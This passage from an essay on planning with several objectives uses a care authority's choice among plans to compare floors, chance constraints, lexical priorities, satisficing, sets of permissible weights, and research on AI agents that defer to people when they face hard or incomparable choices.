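That is 20 more life-years than B provides. If the authority raised the floor to 41, the average would fall to 69 life-years, so the shadow price is one life-year per person. At that price, the penalty method turns the floor into a weighted sum that ranks A and C equally, both above B. The level of the floor then affects only the odds of the lottery.

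The average is also misleading, because two times in three only 10 people will stay at home, and there is no outcome in which 40 do. An average floor is therefore a poor safeguard when the authority chooses once for everyone. It is more reasonable when a planner makes many small, independent choices, because the total will then be close to its average.

### Limits on bad outcomes

The authority could interpret "at least 40 people at home" in stricter ways. The table shows what a planner would do under each interpretation if it maximised average life-years and could again draw lots between A, B, C and D.

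| What must reach 40 | Policy | Average life-years | Chance that at least 40 stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | A with chance 2/3, C with chance 1/3 | 70 | 33.3% |
| The result, at least 90% of the time | B with chance 90%, A with chance 10% | 55 | 90% |
| The average of the worst 10% of results | B with chance 97.5%, A with chance 2.5% | 51.25 | 97.5% |
| Every result | B | 50 | 100% |

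The second row is a chance constraint. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) defines it as a requirement that the total cost stays within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the designer allows. Here δ is 10%, and the planner deliberately uses all of it. The planner also has no incentive to keep failures small. If plan F were available, the planner would give F the 10% chance instead of A, because F gains one more life-year.

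*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) found similar behaviour in simulated control problems. In the simplest one, a standard controller's average cost was 16.38 in runs that stayed within the constraint and only 0.96 in runs that broke it, so the objective strongly favoured breaking the constraint. The paper's alternative optimises performance only in runs that satisfy the constraint. With this method, the average cost of runs that broke the constraint rose to 6.85, while the cost of safe runs barely changed. If the care authority used the same method, life-years gained while fewer than 40 people stayed at home wouldn't count, so the planner would gain nothing by choosing A.

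The third row uses conditional value at risk, the average over the worst results. Tetteh and Fleming applied it to simulated robots that learn to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They tested five standard methods that limit average cost, though not every method on every task. Across three navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst 10% of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

These figures partly reflect the methods' failure to enforce even the weaker rule, a limit on average cost. Eight of the nine reported combinations of method and task broke that limit too. The ninth shows the danger of averages more clearly. Its average cost was 19, within the limit of 25, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139. It also scored only 2.9 on the task, while three other methods scored about 25.

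Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter limits, including some aimed directly at the worst runs. On navigation, the robots almost stopped doing the task before the worst runs came within the limit. On two simulated running tasks, several methods made the worst runs safe while still performing well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that worst cases can be controlled when a system can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. The care authority's plans show why this might be so. Guaranteeing 40 people at home still allows 50 life-years if plan B is available, but only 10 if B and D are both unavailable, because plan C is then the only one that meets the guarantee.

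For the last row, a designer can give any violation an infinite penalty, as *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains. Any policy with a finite expected cost then never breaks the limit. If no such policy exists, every policy has the same infinite cost, and the planner can't distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a certain disaster. Residents can always fall ill unexpectedly, so an authority that demanded certainty would often face this problem.

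### Putting one good first

An authority might instead give health lexical priority, choosing the plan with the most life-years and using the number of people at home only to break ties.

Suppose the authority discovers a new plan E (not the dominated plan E used earlier) that gains 99 life-years and keeps 60 people at home. It dominates B and D, and most people would probably prefer it to A, which gains 100 life-years but keeps only 10 people at home. A planner that puts health first still chooses A, giving up 50 people's places at home for one more life-year.

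The usual remedy is to allow some slack, so the planner keeps every plan close enough to the best on the first good. With 5% slack, it keeps any plan with at least 95 life-years. That leaves A and E, and the planner chooses E because that plan keeps more people at home.

Slack also produces odd results. Inside the 5% band, independence takes complete priority, so a plan with 95 life-years and 61 people at home would beat E. The result also depends on which other plans are available. If someone proposes a plan that gains 105 life-years and keeps nobody at home, the cut-off rises to 99.75 and E drops out. A then beats the new plan because it keeps 10 people at home, so a proposal the authority doesn't choose leaves 50 fewer people at home.

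Uncertainty makes strict priority even harder to accept. Suppose a planner puts preventing deaths first and compares options by their expected number of deaths. If moving a resident from a flat into an institution would cut their chance of a fatal fall by one in a million, the planner would move them, however much independence they lost. Almost every choice slightly changes someone's chance of dying, so options would very rarely tie on expected deaths, and the lower-priority goods would hardly ever affect the decision.

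The authority could tell the planner to ignore changes in risk below one in 100,000. But a thousand decisions that each raise a resident's risk by one in 200,000 would together raise it by one in 200. The planner would accept all of them if it evaluated them one at a time, even though it would reject them as a package.

### Why no formula gives a strict order

In July 2026, Razzaq and colleagues proved that no single score can represent a lexical order of continuous costs, which is essentially Debreu's result applied to robot planning. They add that no fixed weights, in a weighted sum or a weighted maximum, can guarantee the plan ranked first in that order.

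With a weighted sum, A beats E if a life-year counts for more than 50 people at home. A plan with 99.9 life-years and 60 people would raise the required weight to more than 500, and one with 99.99 life-years would raise it to more than 5,000. No weight is large enough for every such plan. An authority that has a complete list of plans can find a weight that works for that list. A planner that is still generating plans has no complete list, so it has to keep the figures separate and compare them in order of priority.

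Randomly generated paths almost never tie exactly on the first cost, so Razzaq and colleagues allow some slack in that cost. With two costs, the chosen path's first cost exceeds that of the true lexical optimum by at most the slack, apart from the planner's ordinary search error. With three or more costs, they show that there may be no limit on how bad the last cost is.

Suppose the authority ranks health first, independence second and liberty third, with 5% slack at each stage. It has two plans:

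| Plan | Life-years | People at home | People free to come and go |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Q | 96 | 60 | 5 |

Under a strict order, the planner chooses P. With slack, Q passes the first stage because 96 is within 5% of 100. Q's figure for independence then sets the second-stage threshold at 57 people at home, which P doesn't meet. The planner therefore returns Q, which has fewer life-years than P and almost no liberty. Razzaq and colleagues suggest approximating the whole Pareto set and looking for the lexical optimum within it.

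*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already used slack to define an acceptable policy in the same way, with a tolerance at each level measured from the best remaining policy. It applied this definition in algorithms for systems that learn by trial and error.

### Radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planners have a practical reason to rank their objectives, which are to give a tumour enough radiation and to spare the healthy organs around it. Traditionally, a planner combines these aims in a weighted sum, checks the resulting plan, changes the weights and tries again. Cristoforetti, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Trading robustness*, describe this process as tedious and note that the quality of the plan depends on the planner's experience.

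Their alternative ranks the objectives and works through them in two phases.

1. In the first phase, the program takes each objective in order and improves it only as far as a set clinical goal. If it reaches the goal, the goal becomes a limit that later steps must respect. If it can't, the best value it achieved becomes the limit.
2. In the second phase, the program goes back and improves each objective as far as possible while it holds all the others at the values they have reached.

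For example, one clinical goal is a mean dose of at most 15 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. If the program could reduce an organ's dose to 12, it could still let the dose rise to 15 to improve later objectives. If the lowest possible dose were 17, the limit would be about 17. The method includes a slack factor, but only to keep the calculation numerically stable. The room for later objectives comes from the clinical goals, because the program doesn't pursue an objective beyond its goal until it has considered the others.

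The same method would help the care authority. Suppose it ranks health first, with goals of 90 life-years and 50 people at home. A and E both meet the first goal, but only E also meets the second, so the planner returns E without needing any slack. The order would matter only if no plan met both goals.

Cristoforetti and colleagues tested different priority orders on scans of one lung cancer patient. They simulated 100 combinations of errors, such as the patient lying slightly out of position. A plan passed a simulation if at least 95% of the target received at least 95% of the prescribed dose. They considered a plan acceptable if it passed at least 90 of the 100 simulations.

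When the dose goals came first, the plan passed in 80 of 100 simulations. A later step that made the dose to the target more consistent raised this to 89, just below the standard. When consistency came first, the plan passed in all 100, but healthy organs received more radiation and the dose followed the tumour's shape less closely. A third version, which combined the dose and consistency objectives at every level, passed in 92.

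One patient's scans can't show which order is best in general, and nobody received these treatments. But the order clearly made a medical difference, so a doctor who chooses an order is making a trade-off. That choice is easier to examine when it is expressed as clinical goals than as a list of weights, because a doctor can say what a dose of 15 gray is likely to do to an organ.

### Aiming for enough

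The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people with limited time and information often do what he called satisficing. They set an aspiration level, which defines what is good enough, and stop searching when they find an option that meets it. According to *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), they may lower the level if the search proves hard and raise it if it proves easy.

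Whether satisficing makes an AI planner safer depends on the target. Some AI researchers hope it will, since a planner that stops at a good-enough plan has less reason to sacrifice everything its objective leaves out. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) notes that if the target lies between the best option and the second best, satisficing is the same as optimising. With A, E and the original plans available, a target of 99.5 life-years leaves only A. A low target doesn't rule out extreme plans either. With a target of 40 life-years, the planner may still return F.

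*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the planner a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration set, which can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. Its example is a shopper who wants 10 pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mixture, for at most €1 each. In this approach, "any trade-offs are built into the aspiration set itself", so the planner never combines the number of apples, the number of oranges and the price into one score.

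The planner first estimates which average totals it can still reach from each situation, and the target must include some of them. It then considers several actions and, for each one, moves the target, shrinking it if necessary, so that the planner could still reach the target after that action. Finally, it chooses among the actions at random, with probabilities that keep the overall average inside the original target.

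Usually many policies meet the target, so the planner can choose a cautious one. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that stay close to a default policy, or that avoid situations from which the planner could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against maximising even these safety criteria, because this might cause the same problems as maximising anything else.

The planner provably meets any feasible target, but only on average. If the care authority asked for between 40 and 60 of each good, the planner could meet that target by tossing a coin between A and C. The authority could avoid this by setting the target as a probability, such as at least a 90% chance that 40 people stay at home, which the method allows.

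The write-up of a two-month research internship, *aspiration based q learning*, reports that systems that have to learn such policies had promising results on simple repeated choices but poor ones in more complex settings. One difficulty is that a target can become impossible to hit partway through. Suppose a system aims for a total of 10, and its first action yields either 15 or 1 with equal probability. If it gets 1, it can collect another 9, but if it gets 15, it can't lose the extra 5, so its total averages 12.5 instead of 10.

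A system can avoid this by planning for both possibilities, but then it needs accurate estimates of what it can achieve from each situation. In the tests, these estimates were often too low. A maximiser can tolerate such errors because it only has to identify the best action. A system that aims for a particular amount needs accurate estimates of how much each action will yield, so satisficing can be harder to learn than maximising.

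Some recent work uses "satisficing" to mean something closer to a floor. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) has a language model maximise one quality of its answers while keeping others above a threshold. In one test, the model maximised helpfulness while meeting a minimum standard of harmlessness. GPT-4, judging helpfulness, preferred its answers to those of the best earlier method by a margin of 22.3 percentage points. The method still maximises helpfulness, so it doesn't remove the danger of pushing one measure too far.

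### Does a floor hide an exchange rate?

An economist could object that these methods only move the trade-off elsewhere. If the planner is choosing among the original four plans and maximises life-years with a floor on the number of people at home, it chooses B when the floor is 50 and C when it is 51. Raising the floor by that one person loses 40 life-years, and whoever set the floor decided whether to accept that loss.

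The objection is right that meeting a floor can mean giving up other goods, and that someone should find out how much. Below the floor, the planner will give up any amount of other goods to gain one more place. That might be reasonable when providing 40 places means losing a few life-years, but indefensible after a budget cut raises the loss to thousands. An authority that publishes the shadow price beside each floor can see when a minimum has come to require a much larger sacrifice than anyone intended.

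The authority need not have had an exchange rate in mind. Its members may be confident that 10 people at home is too few and have no view about what the sixtieth place is worth. They can set a floor using only the first judgement, whereas a weighted sum would require both. The floor doesn't have to be precise here, because any level from 11 to 50 on both goods leads to B. Precision matters when the available plans lie close to the floor, since a small change in its level can then change the result.

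Priority orders are harder to defend in the same way. Few people who say health comes first mean that one life-year is worth 50 places at home, and they usually don't notice that the order implies this until they see a plan like E. Slack and clinical goals bring the order closer to what they meant, but someone has to choose the amount of slack and the goals too.

### Rights as limits on action

Some philosophers would reject the economist's objection altogether when the constraint protects a right. On their view, a right is a limit on what the authority may do to people, rather than a good that the authority should produce in the best available quantity. Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" and contrasted them with a goal of minimising the total number of rights violations.

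Suppose the authority could lock one resident in, against their will and without legal grounds, and use the staff time saved to stop a private company from doing the same to five others. A planner that counts each violation as a loss would lock the resident in, because one violation is better than five. A floor on the number of people free to come and go could lead to the same choice. If the resident has a right in Nozick's sense, the authority may not lock them in, even to prevent more violations by someone else.

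An infinite penalty for violations wouldn't express this view either. If the penalty applied to everybody's violations, the planner would lock the resident in for the same reason as before. It might also spend its whole budget on inspecting private homes, since no other benefit could outweigh preventing a violation. Defenders of side constraints ask only that the authority not commit violations itself, so the authority can still spend money on health.

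In a classical planner, a designer can set a limit through an action's preconditions. For example, "lock the door" could require the resident's consent or a court order. The planner then excludes any plan that locks someone in without one of these, however many life-years the plan would gain. The designer doesn't need to set a weight or exchange rate. Fernández Salguero's similar proposal rejects outcomes that violate rights, whereas a precondition restricts the planner's actions.

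This answers the objection well for acts the authority can simply refrain from. It works less well when the planner is uncertain. Staff will sometimes misjudge whether a resident is able to consent, and a rule against any chance of a wrongful detention would forbid every detention, including those a court would approve. The authority has to decide how much risk of a violation it will accept, and that decision affects other goods. Rights can also conflict, for example if one resident's freedom to wander endangers another.

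The answer also doesn't cover most of the authority's ordinary choices. People's rights may be unable to settle whether it should fund A, B or C, because each plan provides help that costs money and none has to involve anything forbidden. Even if residents have a right to some help at home, the authority has to decide how much help the right requires, which means setting a floor.

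## Planning with several permissible weightings

The care authority still has to choose between plans A, B and C. Its members may not believe that any one weight on health is correct, but still be fairly sure that some weights are unreasonable. Suppose they agree that a reasonable person could give life-years any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to people at home. A life-year is then worth between two thirds and one and a half places at home. The planner can score each plan at every permissible weight, and rank one plan above another only if it scores higher at all of them.

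| Plan | Life-years, people at home | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 10 | 46 | 55 | 64 |
| A+ | 101, 10 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 64.6 |
| B | 50, 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 10, 100 | 64 | 55 | 46 |
| D | 45, 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| F | 101, 0 | 40.4 | 50.5 | 60.6 |

A scores higher than C at some permissible weights and lower at others, so the planner leaves them unranked. A+ is slightly better than A at every weight, but it still scores lower than C at a weight of 0.4 and higher at 0.6, so the planner can't rank A+ and C either.

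The range of permissible weights also ranks some pairs of options that dominance does not. A and C both beat D at every permissible weight, though neither dominates it. A also beats F, which keeps nobody at home.

### Representing incomplete preferences

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called this assumption "perhaps the most questionable" of the standard axioms and developed a theory of utility that doesn't need it. In that theory, a single function gives the better of two ranked options a higher number, but it can also give different numbers to two unranked options. We therefore can't tell from the function alone whether the option with the higher number is better or the two are unranked.

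A set of functions can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, study preferences over lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. They prove that if the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that:

p is at least as good as q exactly when the average of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U

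One of those axioms, independence, requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change how the two rank. The theorem also needs a technical condition that any finite list of possible outcomes satisfies.

With a set of functions, the planner can rank A+ above A while leaving both unranked against C, which it could not do with a single range of scores for each plan. Using ranges means comparing the highest score of one plan with the lowest score of another, even if those scores come from different weights. With a set of functions, the planner compares A+ with A at the same weight each time.

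The planner doesn't need to check every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. If one plan scores higher than another at both ends, it also scores higher at every weight in between, because each of those scores is a weighted average of the two end scores. Two functions are therefore enough to define the authority's ranking. The mathematics is harder with infinitely many functions. Aumann (1964) corrected one of his earlier theorems, which was false as stated but holds when a finite number of linear functions define the ranking.

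### Whether plan B is still a reasonable choice

No single plan beats B at every permissible weight. A beats it only when the weight on life-years is above about 0.44, and C beats it only when the weight is below about 0.56. But B is still not best at any weight. Two rules from decision theory disagree about this case:

- **Maximality** rejects a plan only if some other plan is better at every permissible weight. It keeps A, B and C.
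- **E-admissibility** keeps a plan only if it is best, or tied for best, at some permissible weight. It keeps A and C.

A supporter of E-admissibility can point out that no permissible weight makes B the right choice. A supporter of maximality can answer that rejecting B means choosing A or C, each of which is worse than B at some permissible weights.

The two rules agree if the authority is willing to toss a coin between A and C and judges the toss by its average score. That average is 55 at every weight, so the toss beats B and maximality also rules out B. This argument won't persuade members who dislike both lopsided plans.

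Those members probably don't value the goods by a weighted sum. A sum of square roots, which ranks B first, may describe their view better. Adding that function to the permissible set makes B best under one function in the set, so both rules keep B. E-admissibility is therefore a risky rule if the set leaves out some reasonable way of valuing the goods.

The weights included between the set's two ends also matter. Suppose a new plan, G, gains 58 life-years and keeps 58 people at home. C beats it at 0.4 and A beats it at 0.6, but G is best at 0.5. A designer who stores only the two end weights would get every comparison between pairs of plans right but would wrongly reject G under E-admissibility.

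### Wang's Identification Problem

In a 2025 paper, revised in 2026, Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise when two options are incomparable. He calls this the Identification Problem. It affects agents that return a Pareto set as well as those that maximise a weighted sum.

One of Wang's examples is a self-driving car. At each moment, its planner scores possible paths with weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk among people on the road.

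Wang describes three consequences for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values:

- **Blockage.** If no precise set of weights is correct, designers can't align an agent by finding the correct weights. This would remain true even if every expert on ethics agreed, because they might agree that several sets of weights are permissible.
- **Untrustworthiness.** Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. We would be suspicious of someone who found that choice easy, and Wang thinks we may be similarly reluctant to let an agent that never finds a choice hard make decisions for us.
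- **Unreliability.** Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon. They may also have picked it arbitrarily, or have come to prefer it only by thinking about the choice. A system that learns from the choice alone can't tell which.

Blockage is the most serious of these, because it applies regardless of how people feel about the agent. The argument from trust is weaker. Wang himself points out that people have relied on ordinary software for decades without asking it to recognise hard choices, but he thinks the problem matters more for AI because people use it for more general tasks and supervise it less.

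A language model can easily write that a choice is hard, but Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice. He thinks the model is predicting text in the role of a decision-maker and isn't weighing objectives of its own. This argument seems less convincing when the model's output directly spends money or books a carer, because the authority then faces the consequences of the choice however the model produced it.

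His point about measuring a model's hesitation is stronger. If a model chooses plan A half the time and plan C half the time, the split doesn't show whether the model is uncertain about the facts, the plans are equally good, or the plans are incomparable.

### Earlier claims that AI can't make hard choices

The philosopher Bryce Goodman had already argued for a limit of this kind in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The argument starts from Chang's view that some options are on a par. Machine learning needs an objective function that turns each result into one number, and a single number can't represent parity. Goodman concludes that AI can't resolve hard choices and that people shouldn't ask it to.

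Goodman also criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by observing their choices. He thinks this assumes people already have a reward function to discover. If two options are on a par, a person may have no preference until they commit to one, and the commitment can give them a reason to prefer it.

Goodman's main example is fairness in algorithms. Suppose half the residents of one district will have a serious fall this year, and a fifth of those in another. A program that gives everyone their district's average risk is well calibrated, because half the people it scores at 50% do fall, as do a fifth of those it scores at 20%. But the people who fall had an average score of 50% in one district and 20% in the other, so the program looks unfair by a standard that requires those averages to be equal. Goodman cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg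 and colleagues that such standards generally conflict.

Goodman infers that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par. The proof doesn't establish this, because two standards can conflict even if one of them matters more. He therefore needs his separate argument that reasonable people will always disagree about fairness.

According to Wang, Chang concludes from her theory that a machine that meets a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. Wang objects that neither Chang nor Goodman explains why choices that are hard for people must also be hard for a machine. He adds that they define hard choices in terms of reasons, and he doesn't think any existing AI responds to reasons.

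Goodman's argument works against a single objective function, but a planner that uses several can leave A and C unranked, as in the table of scores above. His claim that people should make the final commitment is separate, and building better software wouldn't refute it.

### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang's proposed solution starts from a theory that Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz present in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021). They represent value comparisons by the set of all permissible preference orderings, and call A and C incommensurable if preferring A to C and preferring C to A are both permissible. They compare the orderings to members of a jury, and suggest that a person who finds a choice hard may be divided in a similar way.

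Wang suggests building an AI agent with several reward models, each of which gives the objectives slightly different weights. The agent would compare two options as follows:

1. If every model ranks the same option higher, the agent prefers that option.
2. If every model scores the two equally, the agent is indifferent.
3. If the models disagree, the agent reports a hard choice.

For the care authority, models with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would all rank A above D. They would not all rank A and C the same way, and this would still be true if A+ replaced A.

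The ensemble resembles robust optimisation, a method for choosing well when some numbers are uncertain. Wang explains that the difference is whether a correct weight exists: robust optimisation assumes there is one that nobody knows, whereas the ensemble assumes there is none. A common robust method picks the plan with the highest worst-case score. Here that is B, whose lowest score is 50, compared with 46 for A and C, even though B is not best at any of the weights. The ensemble would instead report that the choice is hard.

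Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and hasn't tested it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Reward models learned from data also disagree because of training errors, so a split vote could mean either that the options are incomparable or that one model is wrong.

The ensemble also produces very sharp boundaries. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, C is better than any version of A that gains fewer than 70 life-years, and worse than any version that gains more than 145. Increasing A's gain from 144 to 146 life-years therefore changes it from incomparable with C to better than C. Broome's doubt that one particular life-year could mark such a boundary applies here too.

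Hájek and Rabinowicz's theory is less abrupt because one option can be close to better than another if it ranks higher in most permissible orderings. If we count the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 evenly, A ranks above B in about 78% of them and above C in only 50%. If we instead count equal steps in the exchange rate evenly, A ranks above B in 84%, so someone still has to decide how to count the orderings.

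### What a learner infers from forced choices

People whose judgements train a reward model usually have to pick one of two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) examines what happens when the options are incomparable. It models an AI assistant whose only objective is to maximise a person's utility, which the assistant has to learn from her choices. The assistant can carry out a new proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then accepts or rejects the proposal.

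Suppose the assistant thinks a proposal is equally likely to be 10 points better or 6 points worse than the present arrangement. The table compares the average gain from each option with a case where the assistant is certain of a gain of 2.

| What the assistant believes | Act | Do nothing | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of +10 and −6 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4.2 |
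| Certain of +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

The uncertain assistant does best by deferring to the person, even if she occasionally makes mistakes, unless she chooses wrongly more than 37.5% of the time. The certain assistant gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if she ever errs. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy choices. An assistant that made a single best estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred.

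Forcing a person to choose can by itself make her appear to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she values two things but has no fixed way to weigh them, so she uses a slightly different weight each time. Suppose the weight a member of the care authority gives to life-years varies around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. She chooses A over C whenever her weight is above 0.5, which is about 84% of the time. She always chooses B over D, because B is better on both measures.

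Each of her answers was permissible, so none was a mistake. But an assistant that assumes she has one fixed utility function will treat the other 16% of her answers as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate of that function, it will conclude that deferring to her can only make things worse.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't rank the options, and having the assistant learn several utility functions. In one simulation, a system learned two functions from 100 such choices well enough to reproduce the person's decisions. They also prove that, with several functions, deferring to a rational person is never dominated. This doesn't prove that deferring is best, because acting alone may also be undominated.

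Their model also assumes that people keep the present arrangement when they can't rank a proposal against it. An authority that defers in this way would therefore keep whichever of plans A and C it adopted first.

They describe the current alignment procedure as "flawed from the start" because it forces people to choose. Their evidence is a mathematical model and some small simulations, so it doesn't show how much harm forced choices do in a real language model. But forced choices clearly lose information. If many members choose between A and C and split evenly, a single reward function fitted to their answers will score the plans equally. It will then rank A+ above C, even though possibly no member thought that one life-year was enough to decide between them.

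Adding a "can't compare" button may not be enough. Wang doubts that most people can distinguish incomparable options from equal ones, or from a choice they feel unsure about. If someone can't rank plans A and C, it could help to ask her about A+, a slightly improved version of A. If she were only unsure how the plans score on a single scale, she might also be unable to tell A+ from A. If she can see that A+ is better than A but still can't rank either against C, incomparability becomes a more likely explanation. This isn't conclusive, because similar plans are usually easier to compare than very different ones.

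### Handing the decision to a person

A planner that faces a hard choice can ask a person, but that takes time. A self-driving car can't wait for an answer while it decides how much room to give a cyclist. Wang thinks the same is probably true of much algorithmic trading, healthcare and military use. In these cases, handing every hard choice to a person would defeat the purpose of the system and might be dangerous.

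Even when no decision is urgent, a planner that makes many of them can raise more questions than people have time to answer. If the care authority's planner made 10,000 small decisions a day and 5% of them were hard, it would send people 500 questions a day. At ten minutes each, these would take more than 83 hours to answer. The authority could reduce the number by narrowing the range of permissible weights, but the planner would then treat some choices as settled when reasonable people could disagree about them.

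Benavoli and colleagues find that a penalty for asking also changes the assistant's behaviour. In the earlier example, deferring to someone who never errs gains 3 points more than acting alone, so the assistant will stop deferring if the penalty for a question is more than 3 points. If it is certain about the person's utility, any penalty will stop it from deferring. They conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role shouldn't penalise the assistant for asking.

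If nobody is available to answer, the planner could choose at random among the plans that survive maximality or E-admissibility. Wang considers this approach fast and perhaps fairer, and notes that it uses few resources, though he doesn't think it is always appropriate. Random choice suits his holiday example, but most people would be uneasy if Sartre's student had tossed a coin.

The remaining option is for the AI agent to resolve the choice itself. Wang uses "resolve" to mean forming a preference through deliberation where the agent had none, which is more demanding than picking. In the care authority's case, members might visit residents, talk about what they saw, and conclude that weights above 0.48 are no longer reasonable. C would then beat A at every permissible weight.

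To do the same thing, an AI agent would have to revise its own objectives. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem, and argues that no known AI can do it as autonomously as people can. Some systems modify their own rewards, but they follow higher-level rules that people wrote for human purposes.

It isn't clear that solving this problem would be good. An agent that can change its objectives may change them in ways nobody intended, and its aims would be harder for people to understand. There may also be trade-offs that only people should make. Wang's main argument for solving it is that random choices partly release an agent from responsibility. If AI agents can ever be responsible for their choices, which he admits many philosophers doubt, they may need to resolve hard choices to be responsible for those too.

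The objections seem stronger for the care authority. It already has members who can answer for its decisions, and they can change the permissible weights themselves and tell the planner.

### Losing out through a series of swaps

Incomplete preferences can lead to a worse plan when choices come one after another. Suppose the authority has adopted A+. It accepts a swap to C, since neither plan is better, and later accepts a swap from C to A for the same reason. It now has A, which is worse than A+ by one life-year.

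This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lead to a loss. It has the same structure as the value leakage Herlitz describes. Critics of incomplete preferences use money pumps to argue that a rational agent must be able to rank all its options.

The argument is weaker here than against circular preferences. Someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P thinks each swap is an improvement, and so has a reason to keep trading. The authority has no such reason, because incomplete preferences permit each swap without requiring it. But the loss can still happen, since a planner that tossed a coin whenever it was offered an incomparable plan would end up with A a quarter of the time.

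One reply is to choose a whole series of actions in advance. The authority can keep A+, swap once and keep C, or swap twice and end with A. Ending with A is worse than keeping A+, so the authority rules out swapping twice. If it swaps A+ for C, it must then refuse to swap C for A.

This works only if the authority sticks to its decision. When the second offer arrives, A+ is no longer available, and A looks no worse than C. A planner that recalculates from scratch at every step would therefore have no reason to refuse. Choosing in advance also fails if nobody expected the second offer.

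Another reply is to refuse any option worse than one the planner has already passed up. When the authority gives up A+, the planner records this and later refuses A because A is worse than A+. This works even for unexpected offers, as long as the record is complete.

The rule should apply only when the planner can keep or choose an option that isn't worse than one it passed up. If C becomes impossible because its contractor goes bankrupt, and A is the only plan left, the authority should take A even though it once had a better option.

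This rule makes a present choice depend on past offers. An authority that gave up A+ has to refuse A, while another authority with the same plan and the same offer may accept it. A critic may object that past offers shouldn't matter, but neither authority is making a worse choice, because A and C are incomparable for both. The rule uses the past only to choose between options that would otherwise both be permissible, which seems a small drawback given that it avoids a sure loss.

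A stricter rule would limit the planner to weights that fit its earlier choices. Choosing C over A+ makes sense only if the weight on life-years is below about 0.497, and choosing A over C only if it is above 0.5, so the planner could never make both swaps. After enough choices, however, it would have nearly a single exchange rate, and that rate might depend on a few coin tosses.

### Choosing without knowing which plan one will get

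The philosopher Caspar Hare found a different puzzle, which arises under uncertainty. In *Take the sugar* (2010), he imagines a person who can't rank certain prizes and doesn't know where each is hidden. Someone then adds a small bonus to one of the hiding places, which philosophers call opaque sweetening.

Suppose the care authority must sign one of two sealed contracts. A coin toss decided which contract provides plan A and which provides plan C, but the authority doesn't know the result. The left contract also includes a small improvement to whichever plan it provides. C+ is again the version of C that keeps 101 people at home.

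| Coin | Left contract | Right contract | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ | C | Incomparable |
| Tails | C+ | A | Incomparable |

Whichever way the coin landed, the left contract isn't better, so comparing the outcomes one state at a time gives the authority no reason to prefer it. The authority also knows that it would have no preference if it learned the result. It may therefore seem free to sign either contract.

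Another view compares the contracts' overall prospects instead. On this view, the authority should sign the left contract, or "take the sugar". The left contract offers equal chances of A+ and C+, and the right contract offers equal chances of A and C, so each plan on the left is a better version of an equally likely plan on the right.

A planner that averages each contract's scores over the two coin outcomes, at each permissible weight, will agree with the second view, because the left contract averages 55.5 at every weight and the right averages 55. At a weight of 0.4, the left contract scores 17.6 points lower than the right if the coin landed heads and 18.6 points higher if it landed tails. At 0.6, it scores 18.6 points higher on heads and 17.6 points lower on tails. The state-by-state argument treats these large differences as no difference at all because the direction of each depends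 on the weight, even though the left contract has the higher total at every weight.

This is a good reason to sign the left contract if the set of weights correctly represents the authority's values. But it won't convince everyone, because averaging scores at each weight already assumes that prospects are what matter. Someone who favours the state-by-state view can ask why the authority should care about a bonus when it knows that, once it has all the facts, it won't think the bonus made the left contract better.

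The bonuses add up over many choices, but very slowly, because luck with the coins matters much more at first. If the authority signed the left contract 100 times and the coins landed heads exactly 50 times, it would gain 50 more life-years and keep 50 more people at home than if it had always signed the right one. With 51 heads, it would gain more life-years but keep fewer people at home. Always signing the left contract would have a 95% chance of doing better on both measures only after about 126,000 independent choices of this size.

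*Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that several plausible requirements for choosing under uncertainty can't all hold when preferences are incomplete, so anyone who designs a planner of this kind has to give up at least one of them. Giving up the state-by-state requirement has the advantage that the planner will never sign a contract when another has a higher average score at every permissible weight.

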